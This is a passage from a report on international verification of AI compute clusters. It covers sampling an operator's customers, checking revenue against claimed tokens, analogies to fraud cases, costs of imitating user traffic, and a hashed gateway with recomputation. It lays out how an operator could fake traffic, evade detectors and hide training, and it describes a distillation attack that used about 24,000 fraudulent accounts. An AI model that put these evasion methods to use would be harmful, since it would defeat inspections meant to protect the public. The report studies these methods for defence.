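Customers are independent of the operator, want the model's output and pay for it. A subsidiary isn't independent, and neither is a laboratory that uses its own model. A contractor who is paid to send requests and throws the answers away doesn't want the output. People who chat with a free app are real users, and their requests are real inference, but they don't pay, so an inspector has no payments to trace.

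Accounts, connections and revenue are easier to count than customers, but a service can have all three without any customers. One person can open a thousand accounts, and one computer can keep thousands of connections open. Revenue shows only that the operator received money, and the operator may have supplied that money through another company.

### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who controls it | Cost to the inspector |
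|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | The operator, with a copy at each customer | Days of reading, and access to trade secrets |
| Payments | Banks and payment companies | A legal order or the operator's consent, perhaps in several countries |
| Customers' own answers | The customers | Weeks of work, and some loss of customers' privacy |
| Identity records | Whoever runs the accounts, often the operator | Little, if the law already requires them |
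| App installs, domain lookups, marketplace listings | App stores, network companies, marketplaces | Almost nothing |
| Complaints during outages | The public | Almost nothing, but the inspector has to wait for an outage |

A contract is weak evidence by itself, because an operator can sign one with a company it controls. Payments are better evidence if the inspector gets the records from the bank rather than the operator. The inspector can then check where the payer's money came from. If most of it came from the operator, the operator may be getting its own money back.

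*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines how a developer might split up or disguise a training run to avoid regulation. One possible disguise is fake internet traffic that makes training look like inference. The proposed defence relies partly on identity checks. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, already record a customer's name, billing address, card details, network addresses and times of access. Seferis and Fist want these companies to report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, using code numbers to protect customers' names. So far this reporting happens only in part.

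Checks on a cloud company's customers identify whoever rents the chips. If a company rents 10,000 chips and says it runs a chatbot on them, the cloud company knows who the renter is but not who uses the chatbot. The renter keeps the user records. If the cloud company runs the chatbot itself, it keeps all the records, and the inspector has to rely on that same company, which is the one under suspicion, for the list of customers.

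An agreement could at least stop operators from choosing not to know who their customers are. US export rules have a similar provision. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites Commerce Department guidance that "self-blinding", or taking steps to avoid unwelcome information, does not protect a company from liability.

Public signs of customers are easy to check, and the records are kept by companies other than the operator. Before a phone connects to a service, it looks up the service's domain name, and some companies that answer these lookups publish rankings of the most popular names. App stores rank apps, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter show which models their customers use. When a popular chatbot fails, people complain publicly within minutes. An operator can buy installs or generate lookups, but to fake customers convincingly it would have to manipulate several of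 these sources at once. A lack of public signs is harder to interpret, because the service may have only a few large business customers.

### Asking the customers

Auditors often check what a company is owed by writing directly to the people who supposedly owe it. An inspector could similarly write to a random sample of an operator's customers, using addresses from a public register rather than from the operator, and ask what they bought, how much they used and what they used it for.

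The inspector should pick random tokens from the gateway's records and contact the client behind each one. A client with half the traffic would then come up about half the time. Picking clients at random instead could miss the largest ones. For one of Alibaba's models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and a random sample of 29 clients would have a 70% chance of including none of them.

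If a fraction *f* of the tokens belongs to fake customers, the chance that *n* random picks miss all of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 10% fake, 29 picks miss them less than 5% of the time. If 100 picks turn up no fakes, the inspector can be 95% confident that fake customers account for less than about 3% of the tokens. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, they could occupy up to 3,000 chips, if fake and real requests take equal effort. Lowering this limit to 1,000 chips would take 300 picks with no fakes.

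This calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake customer. A front company would answer the letter and confirm everything, so the inspector would also need to check whether the customer has premises, staff, tax records and a product that uses a language model. Most real customers could show the product in a few minutes.

It also matters how many requests the customer sent, because an operator could add fake requests to a real customer's account. The customer would truthfully confirm the contract, and only a comparison with its own records of what it sent would reveal the fake requests.

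Some customers won't reply, and the inspector should count them as unconfirmed rather than fake. If 20 out of 100 picks get no answer, the inspector can vouch for at most about 80% of the traffic. Companies may have good reasons for silence, since a list of customers is valuable to competitors, and private individuals may not want a foreign inspector to know that they use a chatbot. An accounting firm that both sides trust could contact the customers and give the inspector only the totals.

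### Tokens, prices and revenue

If customers pay by the token, the claimed traffic and the price list together predict the operator's revenue. DeepSeek's note about its 24 hours of traffic in February 2025 includes such a calculation, using the prices of its R1 model:

| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Input, not from the cache | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
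| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower than predicted because its V3 model was cheaper than R1, its website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night. An honest operator can therefore fall far short of the predicted revenue.

Suppose another operator claims the same traffic at the same prices. The predicted revenue over 30 days is $16.9 million, but the operator's tax return shows $6 million. The operator explains that half the tokens went to free users and that paying customers got an average discount of 30%. That would lower the prediction to $5.9 million, close to the reported figure. The inspector can test this explanation, because free users on that scale should show up in app rankings and the discounts should appear on customers' invoices.

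The comparison also makes it harder for an operator to justify extra chips by hiding its use of a cache. If none of the 608 billion input tokens had come from the cache, customers should have paid about $702,000 for the day, 25% more than with the cache. Invoices that charge the cached price for 342 billion tokens would contradict the operator's claim that it used no cache.

The check works only if the three figures come from different sources: tokens from the gateway, prices from the public price list or customers' contracts, and revenue from the records of a bank or tax authority. Even then, an operator could pay its own bills through companies it controls. The money would return to the operator, so the cost would be mainly taxes and fees, not the full $16.9 million.

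### Counting customers at Luckin Coffee

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain whose shares traded in the United States, took orders and payments through its app and didn't accept cash. Outsiders therefore relied heavily on the company's own computers for sales figures. On 31 January 2020 the investment firm Muddy Waters posted an anonymous 89-page report, *Luckin Coffee* (2020), which said the company was inventing sales. Muddy Waters is a short seller, meaning it profits when a company's share price falls.

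The investigators sent 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time workers to watch the stores. The workers sat in view of the collection counter from opening to closing, filmed it, and counted the customers who picked up orders and the bags that couriers took away. The investigators threw out any day missing more than ten minutes of video. This left 981 days of observation at 620 stores in 38 cities, or 11,260 hours of video. Another 851 attempts failed, in some cases because staff asked the workers to leave.

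The stores averaged 251 orders on weekdays and 199 on weekend days, or 230 a day overall after allowing for stores that closed at weekends. The investigators estimated 1.14 items per order, which gave 263 items per store per day. Luckin had reported 444 for the third quarter of 2019, which was 69% more.

The count took place mostly in the fourth quarter, so the investigators had to rule out a seasonal fall in sales. They checked another company's data on how many people opened the Luckin app, and found that daily users per store had been 11% lower in the third quarter than during the count. The sample also contained too many older stores (77% had opened by May 2019, against 59% of all Luckin's stores), but if older stores sell more, this would have made the count too high.

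Some investors had a cheaper method. Luckin's pick-up numbers rose by one with each order, so anyone could estimate a store's daily orders by buying a coffee at opening time and another at closing time and subtracting the first number from the second. According to *Luckin Coffee*, store managers received a notice that the numbers would skip at random from 23 November 2019. The investigators tried both methods on 151 of the observed days, and the pick-up numbers implied an average of 106 more orders a day than the observers had counted, or 72% more. The pick-up numbers were not independent evidence of sales, because the company could set them.

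Luckin denied the allegations, and another short seller, Citron Research, defended the company, according to Ding (2020) in *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations*. In April Luckin admitted the fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought charges in December. It alleged in *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud* (2020) that the company had invented more than $300 million of sales between April 2019 and January 2020, created a fake operations database and altered bank records. Luckin agreed to pay a $180 million penalty without admitting or denying the charges. China's market regulator also found forged bank statements and put the number of false orders at 123 million, according to Liao (2020) in *Luckin Coffee Booked Millions of Fake Orders Among Other Wrongdoing, Watchdog Says*.

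The SEC said that Luckin overstated its third-quarter revenue by 45%. If this means that 45% of the reported revenue was false, the reported figure was 82% higher than the true one. That would be close to the figure of about 90% implied by the investigators' two separate findings, a 69% overstatement from the store count and prices exaggerated by at least 12.3%.

An inspector who looked only for accounts, contracts and payments would have found all three behind much of Luckin Coffee's fake business. Restaurant Business' *Luckin Coffee agrees to $180M SEC fine to settle fraud allegations* describes how employees, relatives and others received money in their payment accounts and used it to buy coffee coupons. Most of the fake orders went through shell companies that signed sham contracts to buy coupons and supposedly resold them to the public.

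The observers could detect the fake coffee sales because nobody came to collect the drinks. An inspector at a cluster's gateway would not have this advantage, because fake requests produce real traffic, as if the company's own staff had collected the drinks. The inspector has to trace the output to the person who supposedly wanted it.

The fraud finally came to light during the company's annual audit. Unlike the people in the coffee shops, the outside auditors could examine accounts and question staff.

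### Fake trades on crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges, where people trade digital currencies such as Bitcoin, benefit from looking busy because traders prefer busy markets. Some inflate their figures through wash trading, in which the same party is both buyer and seller, so a trade is recorded but nobody gains or loses anything. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of this in 448 million trades on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. It used three exchanges that held a New York licence with strict requirements as examples of honest trading.

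The sizes of the trades were tested in three ways. The first test used Benford's law, which describes the first digits in many natural collections of numbers. Under this law, a number starts with the digit *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% start with 1 and under 5% with 9. The second test measured how often trades were for round amounts, which people like and trading programs have no reason to prefer. On one regulated exchange, 16.4% of the trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin were for exactly 0.02, while the most common unrounded size made up 2.5%. The third test checked whether large trades became rarer with size at the rate usual in financial markets.

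The regulated exchanges passed every test. More than half of the 26 unregulated ones failed at least half of the tests.

Cong and colleagues then estimated how much of the trading was fake by calculating the normal ratio of unrounded to round trades on the regulated exchanges and treating any excess of unrounded trades elsewhere as fake. In simplified form, if honest exchanges have 70 unrounded trades for every 30 round ones, an exchange with 270 unrounded and 30 round has 200 excess unrounded trades, or two-thirds of its total. By this method, wash trades made up over 70% of the volume on the average unregulated exchange, or about 61% after adjusting for differences such as age and number of visitors. The researchers classified less than 5% as fake when they applied the method to the regulated exchanges.

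The estimate depends on three exchanges being a fair model for the other 26. If honest customers of an unregulated exchange used more trading programs than customers of those three, the method would count some of their trades as fake. Three other exchanges, registered in Japan or Britain, failed only one or two of the tests, yet the method estimated that wash trading made up more than half of their volume on average. Either a lot of fake trading can pass the tests, or the estimate is too high for these exchanges.

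There is other evidence of wash trading on crypto exchanges. The Canadian exchange Coinsquare admitted to about 840,000 wash trades, and a later study of leaked records from another exchange, Mt. Gox, found individual traders filling their own orders. Website visits also did not match the claimed volumes. The 16 least-visited exchanges all ranked below 960th among finance and investment sites, but seven of them were in the top 20 crypto exchanges by reported volume. An inspector could likewise compare an AI service's claimed tokens with its public rankings.

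The tests of trade sizes would be harder to apply to inference traffic. Customers don't choose how many tokens their questions contain, so an inspector shouldn't expect round token counts. Payments are more promising, since people often add round amounts such as $10 or $50 to an account. But Cong and colleagues acknowledge that wash traders may adjust once they know the tests, and an operator could copy payment amounts from a real business.

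### 24,000 accounts

Even an honest operator can be badly wrong about how many customers it has. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

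This is Anthropic's account of its competitors' behaviour. If it is correct, the requests came from outside parties who wanted the output, so they weren't fake demand meant to hide training. But anyone who counted accounts would have seen 24,000 customers, when the actual users were three companies and an unknown number of other people who went through the resellers.

Anthropic found the links through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use, coordinated timing, network addresses and information from other companies. After Anthropic had detected MiniMax's campaign, it released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An inspector could look for the same signs among an operator's clients, starting with payment methods, because comparing them is quick and doesn't require reading anyone's conversations.

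Anthropic had every record of its own service and a strong commercial reason to find the fraudulent accounts. An operator that had created fake accounts itself would not want them found, and the inspector might have only the records it handed over. Moonshot also used several types of account, which made its activity harder to recognise as one operation. After its investigation, Anthropic strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most.

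### Megaspeed and the missing users

Officials already face a similar question about companies that buy AI chips. US rules restrict exports of the best chips to China, so a buyer elsewhere may claim to run a data center for local customers while passing the chips on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest case. A September report from the research organisation C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

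The US government has confirmed that it is investigating Megaspeed. According to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*, the Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that US officials and local police made an in-person check at the company in Singapore the same month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

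The more striking details are allegations. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) repeats a New York Times report of near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and a Malaysian data center where US officials found chips still in their boxes. Those chips were not serving customers, though a new data center might also have some waiting to be installed. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* reports that Nvidia's description of Megaspeed's data centers to the US government differed from Megaspeed's own. Farrell (2026) reports in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* that the Justice Department linked the company to such a scheme in December 2026, which is a prosecutor's allegation and not a verdict.

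Nvidia checked its customer Megaspeed and said in October 2025 that the company was legally qualified, had no shareholders in China and showed no signs of diverting chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. Former US officials thought the company's links to China should have ruled out the sales. Checks on a buyer's legal status and shareholders can't show where the chips are or who uses them.

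Cutting off Megaspeed may not have stopped its supply of chips either. Bloomberg found that the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The imports don't prove that Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed, because other companies build Nvidia's chips into servers and often sell them through intermediaries.

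Nvidia has also tried a more physical check by asking the server makers Dell and Super Micro to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to a report cited in Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). In a separate case, Singapore has charged people over alleged false claims to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use their servers. New charges reported in July 2026 added four companies to that case, according to RANE's *Singapore Enforcement Action Highlights AI Chip Transshipment Risk* (2026).

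A seller needs to know where the chips went, while an inspector of a declared cluster knows where they are and needs to know whom they serve. The slow pace of the Megaspeed inquiry in Singapore, which was still going on more than two years after it began, matters for both. The inquiry may also have met political resistance. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its part after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. An agreement on training would need deadlines for answering questions about customers and an inspector whom no single company or ministry could stop.

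### Honest operators who are hard to check

Some genuine services would do badly on these tests. For example, a cluster might spend 90% of its time on one customer, such as a company that makes a popular coding tool. That customer is easy to find and can confirm its use in an afternoon, but almost the whole claim then depends on what one company says. The inspector should check whether the operator and the customer have owners in common, then test in the same way whether the coding tool's users exist. The customer's own network provider could also confirm how much data the customer exchanges with the cluster.

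An honest operator that sells through a reseller may not know who its users are, only that a marketplace sends it a billion tokens an hour. The marketplace knows more, but it may be in a country outside the agreement and have no duty to answer. Most of Luckin's fake orders went through supposed resellers, so an inspector can't accept a reseller as the customer without checking further. An inspector could reasonably count resold tokens as confirmed only if the reseller allows sampling of its customers. This would give operators a reason to require that access in their contracts.

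Secret government work is even harder to check. An intelligence agency won't confirm what it asks a model, and its requests may never travel over the public internet. The host government could vouch for the work, but under an agreement between states, it is one of the parties being inspected.

An agreement could let each cluster reserve a small declared share of its chips for secret work, which the agreement would treat as unverified. In a 10,000-chip cluster, a 15% share would provide 1.08 million chip-hours in 30 days. Lucid Computing estimates that a model the size of today's largest takes about 6.9 million chip-hours to train, so that share could train one in a little over six months. A 2% limit would stretch that to four years, but a government with several clusters could combine their shares if it could connect the clusters. It would be safer to move all the secret work to a separate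 site with slow links between its chips, where the inspector would not need to know who the customers were.

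## What it takes to imitate user traffic

An operator without customers could fake user traffic by sending data out of the site and having its own machines send requests in. Traffic patterns alone would be easy to imitate if two claims are true. The first is that anyone can generate random data that follows a published statistical pattern, so an operator who has read the studies of Alibaba's traffic can produce the same daily curve and mix of request lengths. The second is that encrypted bytes don't show that any computing took place, because without the key an encrypted answer looks just like random data.

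That conclusion is mostly right for an observer who sees only encrypted traffic, such as a network carrier, but much weaker for an inspector who can follow individual clients or read a sample of the text.

### Generating a realistic pattern

Xiang and colleagues used their study of Alibaba's traffic to build a generator, also called ServeGen, which lets engineers test servers without seeing customers' requests. The user chooses a number of clients and a total request rate. The software gives each client its own arrival pattern and request lengths, taken from a pool modelled on Alibaba's real clients, then combines the requests. The usual, simpler method draws every request from the service's overall pattern, without modelling individual clients.

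The researchers rebuilt three-hour stretches of real traffic with both methods and compared the average request length with the request rate in every three-second window. Both methods matched the overall statistics. But the shortcut varied the request rate too little when traffic was steady, and barely reproduced the link between rate and length that a few large clients create in real traffic. ServeGen came much closer on both points.

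The difference affects engineers' estimates of how many copies of a model they need to run. For ten minutes of traffic containing 30,000 requests, the researchers used each kind of generated traffic to estimate the number needed to meet certain speed targets. The estimate from ServeGen's traffic was 25, which was 4% too many. The estimate from the shortcut's traffic was 12, half the number that the real traffic needed.

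ServeGen also weakens one of the inspector's better tests, which might detect fake clients because they are too similar or because their traffic doesn't add up to the total. ServeGen generates clients that differ from one another as real ones do, and sums their traffic to get the total.

However, the accuracy test was generous, because ServeGen used data from the real clients whose traffic it was rebuilding. The public version contains simplified descriptions of clients instead of the full data. An operator that had never served anyone would have to rely on these descriptions, but one with a real service could model its own customers.

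Zhang and colleagues released a traffic generator with their marketplace study, FineServe. It can replay recorded requests or create new ones from fitted distributions. They found that small models sometimes received several requests within the same millisecond. A standard distribution for the gaps between requests did not reproduce this, so they added a second one. To check the generator, they created 1,000 requests for each group of models and plotted the number per second beside a replay of real traffic. They report a close resemblance, but they aimed for one only "at a macroscopic timescale". Also, 1,000 requests are far too few to test a daily or weekly pattern.

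Both teams judged realism by a few statistics that matter for running servers. Neither tested whether an inspector could distinguish the generated traffic from real traffic. An inspector could also measure things other than those statistics, such as requests that call outside tools or trends over several months, neither of which ServeGen models.

Imitation traffic that matches real traffic on some statistics can still differ on others. In another of Xiang and colleagues' experiments, ServeGen and the shortcut produced traffic with the same overall rate and distribution of lengths. In two out of three cases, the two kinds of traffic still led to different conclusions about how best to divide the chips between prefill and decode. An inspector who keeps records can also apply tests invented later, when the operator can no longer change the traffic.

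### Looking for fakes directly

Research on network security is closer to the inspector's problem. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) compared three artificial datasets of network traffic with recordings from two real networks. The real networks were very different, but their traffic was more similar to each other's than to the artificial traffic.

Generators have improved since then. *A Comprehensive Survey on Network Traffic Synthesis* (2025) reports that those based on deep learning can closely mirror the properties of real traffic. In *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (2026), classifiers trained on artificial encrypted traffic performed about 93% as well as those trained on real traffic. Artificial traffic can therefore be good enough for training classifiers but may still have detectable flaws.

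In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector could distinguish human from machine activity using connection records. They recorded connections on a university network during three terms, including how long each connection lasted and how much data went each way, but not the content. Five experts identified which devices were people's computers and which were machines such as printers, thermostats and servers. Given a day of a device's connections, a neural network told the two groups apart with 94% to 97% accuracy. The researchers then ran a widely used program that simulates a person at a computer. Its scores averaged between 0.24 and 0.31, depending on which term's data had trained the detector, on a scale where scores above 0.5 indicate a human.

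But the researchers also learned from the detector which features had exposed the program. After they made one change to the program's behaviour, it scored higher on all three versions of the detector. An operator with a copy of the inspector's detector could improve its fake traffic in the same way. The experiment may also overstate how well the method recognises simulated people. The neural network had learned to distinguish people's computers from other devices, including servers, and the simulated people ran on servers.

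Real AI services have many automated clients, so detecting that a client is a machine doesn't show that it is a fake customer. Bots are common across the web as a whole. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) cites estimates that they make up 30% to 50% of all web traffic, while "bad bots" account for about 14%.

### Five grades of imitation

The cost of an imitation depends on what the inspector checks. DeepSeek's published day of traffic gives a sense of scale. Its service wrote 168 billion tokens using an average of 1,814 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). An operator who wanted to claim the same service without running it would face roughly these costs:

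| What the operator imitates | Cost per day | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Byte volume | $3 to $29 for bandwidth | Unrealistic timing |
| Timing and request sizes | Little more | Decrypting a sample |
| Plausible text | Up to about $19,000 of chip time | Trained detectors, or rerunning requests on the declared model |
| Outputs of the declared model | About $87,000 of chip time | Contacting the customers |
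| Real outside parties | The same chip time, plus the cost of finding or hiring people | Tracing money and ownership |

**Byte volume.** At 200 bytes per token, the day's output is about 34 terabytes, an average of 3,100 Mbit/s. An ordinary server could send that much random data without using an AI chip. TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* lists the lowest prices in the most competitive markets as $0.03 to $0.07 per Mbit/s per month in the second quarter of 2026, depending on the size of the connection. Sending the data at those rates would cost $3 to $7 a day. At the Tokyo price of $0.28 in TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia*, it would cost $29 a day. The chip time needed to produce real tokens costs at least 3,000 times as much, so byte volume is almost worthless as evidence that the chips are serving customers.

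Making the timing of imitated traffic more realistic would mainly take engineers' time, because traffic generators such as ServeGen are free and better timing doesn't require more data. The operator would also need a small real service to answer inspectors who open accounts. A few chips might be enough, because test purchases don't reveal the service's total volume.

**Plausible text.** Decryption would expose random data, so at this grade the operator needs requests and answers that make sense. A smaller model than the declared one could write the answers. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, compared with 74 billion for R1. Based on operation counts alone, it could do the day's work in 22% of the chip time, worth about $19,000.

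Reusing old text would cost even less, and repetition doesn't prove that traffic is fake. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) removed near-duplicates from the WildChat collection, reducing its English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336. Some of the duplicates may have come from the templated requests that made other researchers suspicious of the collection.

Convincing requests are harder to generate than convincing answers, because most language models have learned to write like assistants rather than users. Naous and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on 2,000 opening messages from each of several sources. It gave real users' messages an average 90% likelihood of being human. Assistant models given detailed instructions to act as users scored 0% to 3%, while small models trained on real users' messages scored 77% to 81%. Training the best of these small models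 took four chips 227 hours, or 908 chip-hours, about 2% of what DeepSeek's service used in a day.

People can fail to tell simulated users from real ones. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the customer, using 8,040 real conversations in which customers contacted businesses. Annotators who saw a real conversation beside a simulated one picked the real one over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the customer, but only 49.5% of the time when the trained model did, which is no better than guessing.

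A trained detector may still identify simulated conversations when people can't. For *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi, Balog and colleagues collected 4,146 real conversations with a shopping assistant and generated 3,549 more with three kinds of simulated shopper. The better simulators came close to real shoppers on overall statistics, such as the number of turns in a conversation. A language model with no special training classified conversations as real or simulated correctly only 57% of the time. After training on examples, it was right 99% of the time, and even a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

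However, a detector's performance depends heavily on its training examples. A detector trained on the crudest simulator recognised only 4% of the conversations from a better simulator. An inspector would need examples of the kind of imitation the operator was using, and the operator would not provide them.

Other experiments with language models as judges had results between these extremes. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), the judge scored the real message higher in 63.2% of 998 pairs and lower in 11.8%, with the rest tied. The best judge in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) picked the real conversation 71% of the time.

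An inspector can look for patterns across many users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that judging each conversation separately can miss them. In Chen and colleagues' data, 51% of real customers gave the business their contact details. When general-purpose models played the customers, the share ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, depending on the model. A service where almost every customer refuses to leave a phone number might therefore be suspicious, even though a single refusal isn't. Chen and colleagues' own model came within a percentage point of the real figure, so an operator with enough real data can train a model to pass this test, as with the others.

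If the inspector can rerun recorded requests on the declared model and compare the outputs, text from a smaller model will fail the check. To pass, the operator has to run the declared model on the fake requests, which raises the cost to the full $87,072. The money may not matter to a government or a large company, but the chips do, because the imitation occupies chips the operator wanted for training.

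An operator could reduce this burden by writing requests that take little work to answer, for instance because most of the input is already in the cache. If an inspector measures how much work the requests need, the operator can free only as many chips as the measurement error can hide. The operator could also buy the answers from another company. At R1's list prices, the day's tokens would have cost about $562,000, more than six times DeepSeek's estimate of its own costs, and the extra traffic might expose the arrangement. If the answers came from another of the operator's sites, the agreement would have to count the chips there too.

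**Real outside parties.** An operator can easily create fake accounts, as the 24,000 fraudulent ones at Anthropic showed, but hiring real people would be expensive. If an average answer took 1,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, DeepSeek's output would be 168 million answers a day. Someone sending one request a minute for eight hours would account for 480 of them, so the operator would need 350,000 people. Paying each of them $10 a day would cost $3.5 million a day, about 40 times the cost of the chip time, and any of them could tell a journalist.

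A few front companies that claimed to run automated agents would cost far less than a crowd of people. They would also give an inspector fewer things to check, though each company would need owners, bank accounts and a product that somebody uses. The operator could instead attract real users with a free service, but the chips serving them would then be doing real inference.

The premise about encrypted bytes is therefore true, but it helps the operator only while the bytes stay encrypted. Once an inspector can check the outputs against the declared model, imitating a service takes nearly as much computing as running one.

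### When most of the customers are real

Partial cover avoids most of these difficulties, because real customers supply most of the realistic traffic. If those customers need 6,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips, the operator only has to explain the other 4,000, and could do so by adding fake traffic or exaggerating how much computation the real traffic takes.

An inspector who can decrypt random samples would probably detect fake traffic that takes little compute to generate. Accounting for 4,000 of the 10,000 chips would require 40% of the apparent tokens to be fake. If the fake tokens were random data, the inspector would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in ten random samples from the token stream (1 − 0.6¹⁰).

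Well-written fakes are harder to find, especially when there are few of them. Suppose the operator hides only 1,000 chips, so that 100 of every 1,000 conversations are fake. A detector as good as Meshi and colleagues' best one would flag about 108 of the 1,000, compared with 10 if all were real, assuming it erred equally often on real and fake conversations. The detector they trained on the wrong simulator would flag about 15, compared with 12 if all were real. An inspector could easily mistake that difference for chance or a quirk of this service's customers.

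Even so, answering those fake requests takes some of the chip time that the operator is trying to free, and all of it if the inspector checks outputs against the declared model. The operator could instead exaggerate the work behind real requests, which takes no chip time. Every conversation the inspector sampled would then be genuine, so the main limit on this kind of cover is how accurately the inspector can estimate how many chips the real traffic needs.

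The training might not appear as one large job either. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify training by the number of chips a job uses. They argue that under an international agreement there is effectively one customer, who could split a large job into smaller ones that wouldn't raise suspicion.

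## Sealed traffic records and recomputed samples

Decrypting a sample of the traffic would expose many fakes, but it would also let an inspector read customers' conversations. Researchers have proposed a way to check the content without showing it to the inspector. A device at the gateway gives the inspector a short code for each piece of traffic, and the operator keeps the traffic itself. Later the inspector picks codes at random, and a secure computer checks whether the matching traffic is what the declared model would have produced.

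### A seal that hides the text

The codes are cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common standard SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

An inspector who receives the hash of an answer on Monday learns nothing about the answer. If the inspector asks for the answer on Friday, the operator has to produce exactly the same text, because an edited version would not match the hash. Without the hash, the operator could rewrite its logs at any time. The hash doesn't show that the original record was accurate, so the later check is still necessary.

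Hashing does not protect very short messages. A model's vocabulary has roughly 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash every possible token and use the resulting table to identify the token behind each hash. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could guess ordinary text of fewer than about seven tokens in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or calculating one hash for every 100 packets.

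### The gateway

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for this purpose. In their main layout, it sits just inside the point where the site removes the internet encryption:

1. A customer's request arrives, and the site's equipment decrypts it.
2. The gateway resets parts of each packet that could carry hidden data, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. It calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends the inspector only the hashes. The operator stores the originals.
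4. The chips answer the request, and the answer leaves through the same gateway, which treats it in the same way.
5. The inspector later picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching records to a secure facility, which runs the requests again on the declared model and compares the results.

The operator has to track which records belong to which hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the cluster sends answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so checking it means running both requests again. Larger groups need fewer hashes but more recomputation per check. With one hash a month, the facility would have to recompute the whole month's answers for a single check.

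Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters copy the light in a fibre without any processor, so the operator can see everything the inspector receives. The operator can calculate the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither controls the result.

The gateway must also be the only way in or out, which requires physical monitoring that the design doesn't cover. Even then, some information could leak out hidden in the permitted traffic.

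### How many records to check

Sampling records works like sampling customers: if a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of the records are false. The chance of missing them all is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the inspector has a 96% chance of catching the operator. The same 3,200 checks would do much worse against rarer cheating:

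| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 27% |

These figures don't depend on the size of the cluster. If each record contained a 1,000-token answer, the facility would have to recompute 3.2 million tokens. One chip generating 1,000 tokens per second could do that in under an hour.

An operator could pass this check only by doing nearly as much computing as a real service. If it relayed the requests to a second site instead, it would have to account for the hashes of the requests it forwarded and the answers it received. But the operator would still pass if the requests came from its own script rather than from customers.

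### Chips that leave no record

Recomputation alone can't detect partial cover. If some of the chips train a model and exchange data only with one another, the inspector could recompute every gateway record and find nothing wrong.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that after enough successful checks, the inspector can be confident that the operator had no spare time or capacity for hidden work. This is true only if the recorded requests needed nearly all of the cluster's capacity. To find out, the inspector has to do compute accounting, which means adding up the computing those requests required and comparing it with what the cluster could do.

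Baker and colleagues set out several versions. The one that relies least on new sensors counts the hours when the chips were active and compares them with the hours that the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = operations in the declared work ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation)

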